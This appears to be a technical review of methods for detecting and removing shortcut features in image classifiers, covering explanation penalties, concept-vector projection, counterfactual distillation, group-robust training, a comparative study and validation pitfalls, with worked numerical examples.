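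Penalising a model for using features masked as irrelevant discourages it from relying on those features, but it can still rely on other irrelevant ones. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) instead have annotators mark a small region that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of bird. They argue that this is easier than listing every mistake a model might make.

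The method alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary training step on the complete image. The second blacks out everything except the marked region, runs the result through the early layers of the network, and then adjusts an extra layer so that the internal features of the complete image become more like those of the marked region.

The second step changes only the extra layer. Tao and Shokri keep the steps separate because the prediction error and an explanation penalty can push the same weights in opposite directions. In the logistic example above, the penalty cancelled about half the increase in the core feature's weight. Tao and Shokri also cite a 2022 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that penalties often do no better than training on labels alone.

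In one experiment, networks were trained to distinguish simple drawings of foxes and cats, which differ only in whether the head is a triangle or a circle. The training sets had equal numbers of foxes and cats. The bodies were then removed from the test drawings to check whether the networks used the heads.

| Training drawings | Labels only (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Two-step method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
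| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

The gradient penalty gave no consistent benefit. The two-step method helped most when there were few drawings, and its advantage disappeared with 1,000 drawings of which only 10% showed foxes. Networks retrained with the two-step method also agreed with one another more often. With 60 training photographs of the two bird species, pairs of them gave the same answer 87% of the time, compared with 58% for networks trained on labels only.

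When Tao and Shokri added coloured or white squares to the training images as shortcuts, their networks were still the most accurate on images without the squares. But these networks had at most three convolutional layers and distinguished only two classes, so the results may not hold for larger models. Tao and Shokri also acknowledge that the method can't force a model to use only the marked region.

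### What people have to supply

| Method | Supervision |
|---|---|
| Gradient or influence-function penalty | Masks of irrelevant features on some training examples |
| Series of models | No masks, but an expert to choose among the models |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | Masks, a rule that generates them, or target scores for groups of features |
| Interactive correction | A person who reviews explanations during training |
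| Energy loss | Boxes around the objects, on as few as 1% of the images |
| Perturbations | Masks and a realistic range for the masked features |
| Region penalty | Masks on about 20% of the examples and a size for the region |
| Two-step method | Masks of a region that is enough to justify the label |

Tao and Shokri give crowd-work prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. If an image with a box incurs both charges, it costs four times as much as one with only a label. They found that with marked regions, a model needed three to ten times fewer images to reach a given accuracy. At these prices, a tenfold reduction saves money but a threefold one doesn't, unless the images are expensive or rare. Drawing boxes on 1% of 10,000 photographs would add only $3.60 to the $120 for labels. Masks for medical images would cost far more, because a specialist has to draw them.

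Most of these methods also need some data without the spurious correlation, at least to choose the strength of the penalty. For the harder version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit. A developer without such images has to use a rule such as Ross and colleagues' rule, which balances the penalty against the prediction error.

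Masks address only the shortcuts that someone has marked. Ghitu and colleagues warn that penalising one shortcut may make a model rely more on another. This happened when Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick classifier, which then relied more on earrings. Masks also work poorly for a shortcut such as gender, which affects much of a face and overlaps with the core features. In that case, a developer can penalise the model's sensitivity to a concept vector or change the training data.

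## Correcting a model by changing its representations or its data

When masks can't isolate a shortcut, a developer can change the network's internal activations so that later layers no longer receive it, or change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Projecting out a concept vector

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* proposes a family of corrections called class artifact compensation (ClArC). They assume that the shortcut corresponds to one direction in the activations of some layer, given by a concept vector v of length 1. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step after that layer that replaces each activation a with

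a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v.

The reference point z is the mean activation of examples without the shortcut. The formula replaces each example's value along v with the reference point's value, which is the same for every example. The activation's components perpendicular to v don't change.

For example, suppose v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 1). For the activation (2, 5), v · a is 5 and v · z is 1, so

a′ = (2, 5) − (0, 5) + (0, 1) = (2, 1).

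The activation (2, −3) also becomes (2, 1), so the later layers can't tell the two examples apart.

P-ClArC needs no retraining if the shortcut appears in only one class, such as a watermark found only on some photographs of horses. The model already classifies photographs without the watermark correctly, and the projection makes every photograph resemble one of these. In other cases the developer retrains only the layers after the projection, because the earlier layers, if retrained, could learn to encode the shortcut in a different direction.

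An augmentative version, A-ClArC, sets z to the mean of the examples that have the shortcut, so that every example appears to have it. This version always requires retraining the later layers, which would otherwise assign every example to the shortcut's class.

The projection changes all examples, including those without the shortcut. It leaves the core feature intact only if that feature is perpendicular to v, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the core feature adds (3, 4) to the activations, and that the later layers add the two numbers and answer B if the total is above 4. An example with the core feature and no shortcut has a total of 7, so the model correctly answers B. With v = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0), the projection turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), so the total falls to 3 and the model wrongly answers A. Retraining the later layers could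 repair this, because the first number still indicates the core feature. If the core feature lay entirely along v, the projection would remove it completely and retraining those layers could not recover it.

Removing one direction can also remove too little. Suppose a copyright tag changes the activations by (0, 2, 0) when on the left of a photograph and by (0, 0, 2) when on the right. The average change is (0, 1, 1), so v points in that direction. With a reference point of zero, the projection turns the two changes into (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), while a photograph without a tag stays at (0, 0, 0). A later layer can still detect the tag by checking whether the second and third numbers differ.

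Schnake and colleagues, who removed the marks on handwritten digits, similarly argue that a shortcut removed from the input can't re-emerge through another part of the network. Removing it there requires a set of patterns that separates the shortcut from the rest of the image, which would be hard to find for gender.

### Fitting the vector

The vector should be fitted to examples of a single class. Suppose one neuron records the core feature and another the shortcut, both as +1 or −1, in the 49/1/1/49 data. The two agree in 98% of examples, so the shortcut's covariance is 0.96 with the first neuron and 1 with the second. A vector fitted to all the data therefore points along (0.96, 1), almost halfway between the two features. Projecting it out, with a reference point of zero, moves the large groups from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to about (0.02, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.02), which removes nearly all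 the information that separated them. Within one class the core feature is constant, so the vector is (0, 1) and points along the shortcut alone. But if a class contains very few examples of one of the shortcut's two values, the vector depends heavily on those few.

The method of fitting matters too. The usual concept vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier. An alternative is the covariance of each neuron with the shortcut,

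v ∝ Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄),

where t is 1 if the example has the shortcut and 0 otherwise, and ā and t̄ are the means.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of vector on three shortcuts that they could add to any image: a timestamp on photographs, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and a message hidden in the least significant digits of the pixel values of skin images. They measured how adding a shortcut changed the activations, then compared this change with the vector. In the VGG-16 network, the covariance vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, while vectors from four kinds of linear model, including the support vector machine, stayed below 0.6. Two other networks gave similar results.

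The explanation is the same as for suppressor variables. A classifier that uses a second neuron only to cancel noise in the first has weights along (1, −1), but adding the shortcut changes only the first neuron, for instance by (1, 0). Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves (0.5, 0.5) of that change, which the later layers can still detect. Projecting out the covariance vector, which is (1, 0), removes the whole change.

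Heatmaps did not reveal the problem. Dreyer and colleagues made heatmaps of the parts of each image that contributed most to its value along the vector, and for these three shortcuts the heatmaps highlighted the right thing for every vector they displayed. An auditor should therefore measure the alignment by adding the shortcut to images, where possible, though this is much harder for a shortcut such as gender.

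### Penalising sensitivity to the vector

Instead of changing the activations, Dreyer and colleagues train the later layers to ignore the shortcut's direction. Their method, right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), adds a penalty to the prediction error:

λ(∇ₐf · v)².

Here f is the model's output as a function of the activations a, and ∇ₐf · v is how quickly the output changes along v. The penalty works like the input-gradient penalty in the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, but it applies to one internal direction, so the developer only needs to know which images have the shortcut, without marking where it is. As with P-ClArC, the layers up to the one that supplies the activations stay fixed.

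In the example where the core feature adds (3, 4), the model's output is a₁ + a₂, so its slope along v = (0, 1) is 1. Training lowers the weight on a₂ to reduce the penalty, then raises the weight on a₁ to reduce the resulting prediction error. With weights of 7/3 on a₁ and 0 on a₂, the core feature still adds 7 to the output, and the shortcut adds nothing.

With several classes, the developer has to combine their outputs before taking the gradient. Adding them can hide the shortcut. If moving along v raises one class's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues recommend giving each class a random sign for each example. The two signs differ half the time, and the combined slope is then 6 or −6.

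The developer can also penalise the model's use of a feature for only one class. For example, snow may be a shortcut for "wolf" but a good reason to answer "ski slope", and P-ClArC would remove it for both.

Dreyer and colleagues compared heatmaps before and after correction. The input-gradient penalty reduced the model's attention to the timestamp, and to shirt collars in a hair-colour task, where many of the dark-haired men wore suits. It tended to fail for brightness and the hidden message, which have no particular location. RR-ClArC reduced attention to the shortcuts most reliably. Like the input-gradient penalty, though, it controls the slope only at the training examples, so the output can still change between them.

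### Adding counterfactual examples

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), the method that Bender and colleagues develop, corrects the training data. It has four steps:

1. For each image, a program generates counterfactual examples that change the model's prediction.
2. A teacher, who knows the task, decides whether the correct label has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, the model was responding to something other than the core feature. The developer adds the new image to the training data with the original label.
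4. The developer retrains the model on the enlarged dataset, and can then repeat the process.

In the blond-hair task, for instance, the program turns pictures of blond women into pictures of blond men. The new pictures keep the label "blond" and are added to the data, which had very few blond men.

Suppose the training set has 800 images, with 392 in each large group and 8 in each small one, and the program makes one counterfactual of each image. If the model relies only on the shortcut, every counterfactual changes only the shortcut and so moves to the other group with the same label. Each small group gains 392 images and each large group gains 8, so all four end up with 400 and the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Counterfactuals that changed the core feature would mostly belong to the large groups, so the developers discarded them in the experiments below.

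The method needs no labels for the shortcut, and in principle it can correct several shortcuts at once. It can work even when the small groups are empty, because the generator can create the missing examples. ClArC, by contrast, needs at least one class that contains images both with and without the shortcut.

The teacher can be a person or a program. Bender and colleagues describe an "oracle" teacher (a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation) and a program that checks whether the change falls within a known outline of the relevant object.

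### Two methods that use only group labels

Two popular corrections use no explanations but do require someone to label the groups.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the core feature and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The size of the smallest group limits the size of this dataset. The examples should also be ones the model wasn't trained on. In training, an example affects the weights roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a memorised example with p = 0.999 has 1/400 of the effect of one with p = 0.6.

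*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. A common version trains on all the groups but gives more weight to those with high past losses. Memorisation is a problem here too, so developers combine the method with strong weight decay. They can also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they choose. For groups of 8 and 392 examples, this term is seven times larger for the smaller group.

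### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared all these methods except A-ClArC. They trained a ResNet-18 image network from scratch on five datasets, then applied each correction to the same trained network. They made two versions of four of the datasets, a symmetric one with the 49/1/1/49 proportions and an asymmetric one in which half of class A's images have the shortcut but almost none of class B's do (25/25/49/1). Each version has 800 training images, so each 1% group has eight. They used the fifth dataset, Follicles, in its natural proportions.

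DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods received the true group labels, while counterfactual distillation had an oracle teacher. The table gives average group accuracy on test data, with means calculated from the nine rows.

| Setting (%) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
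| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
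| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual distillation had the highest accuracy in six of the nine settings. In the blond-hair task, where the shortcut is gender, it was the only method that helped substantially. Delzer and Bender attribute its success to the new images, since the other methods had to learn what the small groups look like from the same eight examples.

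It made no difference to average group accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where the shortcut is the colour of the tissue images from each hospital. DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each gained about six points. Delzer and Bender could not find out why it didn't help. The counterfactuals looked realistic to them. Some changed the cells and others mostly changed the colour, but a pathologist would be needed to judge whether the labels were still correct.

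The two leading methods were closer together in worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
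| Mean of all nine settings | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Counterfactual distillation led in only four settings by this measure, and its mean was three points higher than RR-ClArC's. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it reduced performance on the worst group, so a hospital that cared most about the patients the model served worst would have chosen Group DRO there.

Together, the two measures also show whether a correction lowered accuracy on the large groups. On the symmetric version of Squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%. The four groups averaged 61.3%, and none was below 50.3%, so the two large groups can't have averaged more than about 72%, whereas the uncorrected network had classified them almost perfectly. Plots of the networks' decisions show the same loss, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the small groups without it.

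DFR did best on Follicles and the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and hardly changed the network's results on the symmetric version of Squares. On most of the datasets, its balanced set contained only 32 images, which the network had usually memorised already, so there was little error to learn from. On Follicles, the set contained 372 images, and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

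### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The main reason for caution is the oracle teacher, which Delzer and Bender trained on a version of the data with equal groups. A developer who had such data could train the final model on it and would not need a correction. Using the oracle in place of a human expert is reasonable in an experiment. But an expert who spent five seconds on each of the roughly 4,000 counterfactuals per dataset would need more than five hours and would make some mistakes. On Camelyon17, the expert would have to be a pathologist.

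The other methods also had help, because they were given the true group of every image. We can't say which kind of help was more useful. Someone has to identify the shortcut before anyone can label the groups, but an expert who can recognise blond hair can help without suspecting that gender is the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender retrained DFR's last layer on training images so that every method would start with the same data, although DFR's inventors recommend using held-out data. They acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. They also applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. Earlier studies had found that both methods worked well when each small group had hundreds of examples.

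Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the earlier paper on counterfactual distillation. This doesn't invalidate the results, and they report the failure on Camelyon17. They also searched many more settings for the ClArC methods than for their own, which mostly ran with default settings. But the larger search did not necessarily help the ClArC methods, because they had to choose among the results using validation data with only two images in each small group. They chose the settings for counterfactual distillation using the oracle's feedback, which did not have this problem.

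Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Each setting had only one trained network, and the Follicles test set was a tenth of a 1,507-image collection, so the 1.2-point lead over DFR there means little. When SpRAy supplied the group labels for the symmetric version of Squares, they were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. If the same method can vary by seven points, a lead smaller than that is weak evidence, and only three of counterfactual distillation's six leads were larger.

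### Corrections with imperfect group labels

SpRAy's labels were usable in only five of the nine settings, and some of the usable labels were inaccurate. For three of these settings, the next table compares the average group accuracy achieved using the true labels with that achieved using SpRAy's labels.

| Method and labels (%) | Squares, symmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
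| Uncorrected | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 61.3 | 56.3 | 79.2 |
| Group DRO, SpRAy labels | 64.2 | 59.6 | 73.5 |
| P-ClArC, true labels | 78.6 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | 76.1 | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC, true labels | 79.6 | 68.7 | 79.8 |
| RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | 86.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

RR-ClArC's performance declined the most, and on Follicles it did worse than no correction. P-ClArC, which uses the same kind of concept vector, improved average group accuracy in all five settings, so errors in the vector probably don't fully explain RR-ClArC's decline. RR-ClArC's results also changed sharply with small changes in its hyperparameters, which makes choosing poor values more likely when the labels are wrong.

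P-ClArC is also much faster. Retraining the later layers usually took one or two minutes and needed at most 25 passes through the data. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes, and each took 10 to 100% longer than in ordinary training. Counterfactual distillation took the most computation because it has to generate images. With P-ClArC, however, the developer still has to find the right layer for the projection. The best layer for Squares was the first convolutional one, which suits a shortcut as simple as brightness. For blond hair, the best layer differed even between the two versions of the dataset.

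A developer with reliable group labels and little time could reasonably start with P-ClArC. If every group has plenty of unused examples, DFR is even simpler. Counterfactual distillation is most attractive when nobody can name the shortcut but an expert can easily judge the altered images.

### Removing features from a language model

Delzer and Bender tested only image classifiers with two classes, so their ranking may not hold for text. The idea of removing a shortcut from the activations still applies to text, and a sparse autoencoder can provide the directions without labeled examples.

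Suppose a classifier built on a language model predicts people's professions from short biographies, and that most of the nurses in its training data are women and most of the professors are men. An auditor looks at the features that contribute most to the predictions and selects those that seem to respond only to gender, such as features for pronouns or first names. To remove one, the developer subtracts its contribution from the activations:

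h′ = h − fⱼdⱼ.

Here fⱼ is how active the feature is and dⱼ is its direction.

This removes less than a projection does. If h = (5, 4), fⱼ = 3 and dⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), the feature contributes (1.8, 2.4), so h′ = (3.2, 1.6). A projection along the same direction, with a reference point of zero, would give (1.28, −0.96), because it also removes what other features contribute along that direction. Removing a single feature may therefore do less damage to a core feature that isn't perpendicular to it. But this depends on the autoencoder dividing the activations into features correctly, and autoencoders trained with different seeds divide them differently.

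The auditor can also make mistakes in choosing which features to remove. A feature that seems to represent female pronouns in biographies may do something else in other text, and removing it could lower accuracy for no benefit. Information about gender may also remain in features that the auditor overlooked, or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the developer retrains the classifier afterward, it can learn to use this information.

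The auditor can test for this by changing the names and pronouns in new biographies and counting how many predictions change. The biographies should come from more than one source, because removing a feature can have much less effect in sentences with a different structure, as Munigety found in GPT-2 small.

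## Checking that a correction worked

After a correction, the developer has to check whether the model still uses the shortcut. Looking at the explanations again provides only weak evidence if the correction trained the model to produce good ones.

### Explanations used as training targets

Suppose a developer has trained a pneumonia model with a penalty on its input gradients at the hospital token. The penalty lowers these gradients whether or not the model stops using the token, since a gradient can be zero at every training example while the output still depends on the token. Say the token disappears from the heatmap in 95% of cases when the correction works and in 90% when it fails. A developer who gave the correction a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 51% after seeing a heatmap without the token.

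The model's accuracy on new data from each group is better evidence. So is testing it after adding the token to some X-rays and removing it from others, as for the spurious score. An explanation method that wasn't used in training can also help. In the earlier patch example, the gradient was zero at both training points. Integrated gradients, with the image without the patch as the baseline, would give the patch an attribution of 1 because they include the gradients between those points.

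### Better heatmaps without better predictions

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether heatmaps and predictions improve together. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, and 90% of the positive training cases came from one collection. In a second task, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training cases had the same view (front-to-back or back-to-front). The validation and test data reversed these proportions, so a network that relied on the collection or the view would do badly on them.

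Masks marked the parts of each image that the networks should use. For the heart, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it was a set of boxes that experts had drawn around signs of the disease. The methods included the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty and GradMask, a similar penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two classes' outputs. A third, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and original images. As a simpler alternative, Viviano and colleagues trained networks only on the shuffled images.

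They trained each network with ten random seeds. To score a heatmap, they selected as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area these pixels shared with the mask by the total area the pixels and mask covered. The table gives this overlap for input gradients.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
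| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff improved pneumonia detection the most, but its heatmaps matched the experts' boxes slightly less well than before. With occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, the overlap fell from 0.08 to 0.04. GradMask had the best heatmaps for pneumonia, yet its networks did no better than guessing. Their AUC rose from 0.20, so they probably relied less on the view, but they had not learned to recognise the disease.

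Heatmaps and predictions did improve together on artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a bottom corner. A mask can exclude such a box, but it can't exclude the effect of an X-ray's view, because the view changes the appearance of the lungs as well as everything around them.

The overlap measures whether a heatmap is plausible, so it can't show whether ActDiff's networks used the lungs in a way the heatmaps didn't capture or used something else that happened to generalise. Viviano and colleagues caution that they studied only small medical datasets with large shifts between training and test data. But their results show that a better heatmap can't replace a test of the predictions.

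Some corrections made models worse when there was no shortcut to correct. On heart X-rays where disease was not linked to collection, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, but allowing a much weaker penalty restored it. On X-rays where pneumonia was not linked to the view, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and a weaker penalty did not help.

### Validation data that share the shortcut

In those experiments, Viviano and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty on validation data with the reversed proportions. They also tried validation data with the same proportions as the training data, which is what most developers have. The ordinary heart network then had an AUC of 0.96 on the validation data and 0.64 on the test data. GradMask had the highest validation AUC, 0.98, and training on shuffled images had the lowest, 0.93. On the test data, training on shuffled images did best, with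 an AUC of 0.78, while GradMask had 0.74.

Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend taking the validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. The developer doesn't need to know exactly what differs there. Without such data, the developer can calculate the model's accuracy on each group separately, but this requires enough examples in the small groups.

### How small groups defeat validation

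In most of the validation sets that Delzer and Bender used, each small group had two images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that is right half the time gets both images right in a quarter of draws and appears perfect. A model that is right 95% of the time gets at least one wrong in about 10% of draws.

Trying many settings makes lucky results more likely. With two small groups of two images each, a model that is right half the time classifies all four correctly with probability 1/16. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is

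1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72.

Versions of the same network make similar mistakes, so the true chance is probably lower. But a long search can still end with a model that did well only by luck.

Even much larger groups leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% margin of error for a group with n examples and accuracy p is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The smallest group in the blond-hair test set had 165 photographs, so the margin is about 8 points when p is 0.5. In the symmetric version, counterfactual distillation scored 52.1% on its worst group and RR-ClArC scored 55.8%, a difference of six photographs. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 photographs in the group.

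Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and each group has 25 examples, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72% on average. Reporting the accuracy and size of every group is better.

If the shortcut is easy to edit, the developer can enlarge the small groups. For example, one validation set for smiling faces had 98 non-smiling faces with a faint watermark and two with a bold one. Making the watermark bolder on the 98 would give 100 non-smiling faces with a bold watermark, and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

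### When noisy labels beat true ones

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, SpRAy's imperfect group labels sometimes led to better results than the true ones, as with P-ClArC on the follicle images (78.3% compared with 76.6%). This is probably because Delzer and Bender chose the wrong version of the model when they had the true labels. They chose the version with the best validation score, which used a concept vector from a linear classifier. Changing only that vector to a covariance vector would have given 81.1% on the test data.

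The opposite happened with RR-ClArC on the symmetric version of the smiling faces. Using SpRAy's labels, Delzer and Bender selected a version that scored only 57.0% on the test data. Another of the 20 versions with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model they got with the true labels. SpRAy's labels were therefore good enough to correct the model, but mislabelled validation images led them to choose the wrong version.

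This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between two correction methods comes from the methods themselves. Group DRO gave more consistent results, probably because it had few settings to tune. A developer with little validation data should try fewer settings and test several of the leading versions on fresh examples. The final test must use examples that played no part in choosing between those versions.

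### Feedback accuracy

Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactual examples that the teacher accepts, can be used to choose a model without group labels. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it because validation accuracy can't be trusted when the validation and training data come from the same pool.

Suppose a program makes four counterfactuals for each of 200 validation images, and the teacher accepts 120 of the 800 before the correction and 640 after it. Feedback accuracy, the share the teacher accepts, rises from 15% to 80%. Every image contributes to this figure, not just the few in the small groups. Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy to choose the final model after several rounds of correction.

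A high score means only that the model and the teacher agree about what changes the label. If the teacher is another model trained on the same biased data, it may accept a bolder watermark as a change from "not smiling" to "smiling". An unbiased person can also make mistakes. If the teacher wrongly accepts one in ten of the counterfactuals that should fail, a model with a true score of 50% gets 55%. Delzer and Bender used an oracle teacher, so their experiments don't show how well the measure works with a human expert.

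Counterfactual distillation also trains the model on images from the same generator and teacher that feedback accuracy relies on, so feedback accuracy has the same weakness as a heatmap that served as a training target. When Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to choose how long to train on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the corrected model did worse on its worst group than the original model did.

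### When another shortcut takes over

Each dataset in the comparison by Delzer and Bender had one intended shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied two at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures that each show a car in the centre, another object to the right, and a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object are both shortcuts, and each matches the car's label in 95% of training images. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 training images.

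When images contained two shortcuts, the background and an object, many correction methods reduced reliance on one but increased reliance on the other. Worst-group accuracy can miss this because it usually reflects the images in which both shortcuts are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy fell when only the background, only the object, or both were misleading.

They also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test photographs raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for a standard network and by 52 points for a network trained on restyled images to reduce its reliance on texture. But the watermark lowered accuracy over all classes by 17.3 points for this network and 26.7 points for the standard one, so which network relied on the watermark more depends on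 the measure used.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how correcting one shortcut can expose another. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength, and the answer is right if the features that favour the correct label outweigh those that favour the wrong one. Suppose the strengths are 5 for the car, 4 for the background and 6 for the object. The table gives the correct label's lead, which is negative when the model is wrong.

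| Misleading features | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Background | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Object | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| Both | −5 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the background makes the model fail when only the object is misleading, because it had relied on the background to classify those cases correctly. Worst-group accuracy stays at 0%, while average group accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. If the object is removed instead, the model classifies every group correctly, because the car outweighs the background, the only remaining shortcut.

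In this example the model gives the object the same weight as before, so a larger drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has learned to use the other shortcut more. The developer can check for that by changing only the object and comparing how far the model's score moves before and after the correction.

In simulations with three or five shortcuts, Alavi's theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 cases when the edits covered every training example. When the edits covered only half the examples, 35% of the predicted declines occurred. Deep networks trained on images also showed the predicted pattern.

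Testing shortcuts one at a time can miss a problem. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 5 and two shortcuts have strengths of 3 each. When all three agree, the correct label leads by 11. Reversing either shortcut alone reduces the lead to 5, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but reversing both reduces it to −1, which makes the prediction wrong.

Alavi also derives an upper limit on the model's error after edits to known shortcuts. Ignoring sampling error, it is

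error on ordinary data + (share of predictions that the edits change) / (1 − share of faulty edits).

A faulty edit is one that accidentally changes the core feature. If the error rate is 5%, 4% of predictions change and at most 10% of edits are faulty, the limit is 9.4%. Allowing for sampling error with 1,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 edits raises it to about 19%. To establish the 10% figure, someone would have to inspect 39 edits and find none faulty. The limit applies to one kind of edit at a time, so it doesn't cover combinations of edits or shortcuts that nobody has thought to edit.

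There is less evidence about how shortcuts interact in language models. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in models for text and images, but does not settle how the shortcuts affect one another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, also leaves this question to future research. An auditor can still test for interactions in a particular model. If a reward model may favour long answers and bullet points, the auditor could add padding to some answers, bullet points to others and both to a third set, then compare the scores.

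### An order of checks

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't establish that it uses relevant features. Developers should therefore first check whether the model still uses the shortcut they corrected, then look for others.

1. Measure the accuracy of every group on examples that played no part in training or in choosing the model. Reopen the audit if the small groups have not clearly improved, or if any group has become worse by more than its margin of error.
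2. Add the shortcut to new inputs and remove it from others. Reopen the audit if this still changes the model's scores more than a neutral edit of the same size does.
3. Edit the other known shortcuts, separately and together. Reopen the audit if the model responds to any of them more strongly than before, or if a combination changes its predictions.
4. Explain some predictions with a method that the correction did not use, including predictions for inputs that contain the shortcut. Reopen the audit if the explanations highlight the old shortcut or an unexpected feature.
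5. Repeat the correction with several random seeds. Reopen the audit if some of the resulting models fail the earlier checks.
6. Test the model on data from another source. Reopen the audit if accuracy falls and a change in the meaning of the labels or the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain it.

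## Checking the reasons a language model writes

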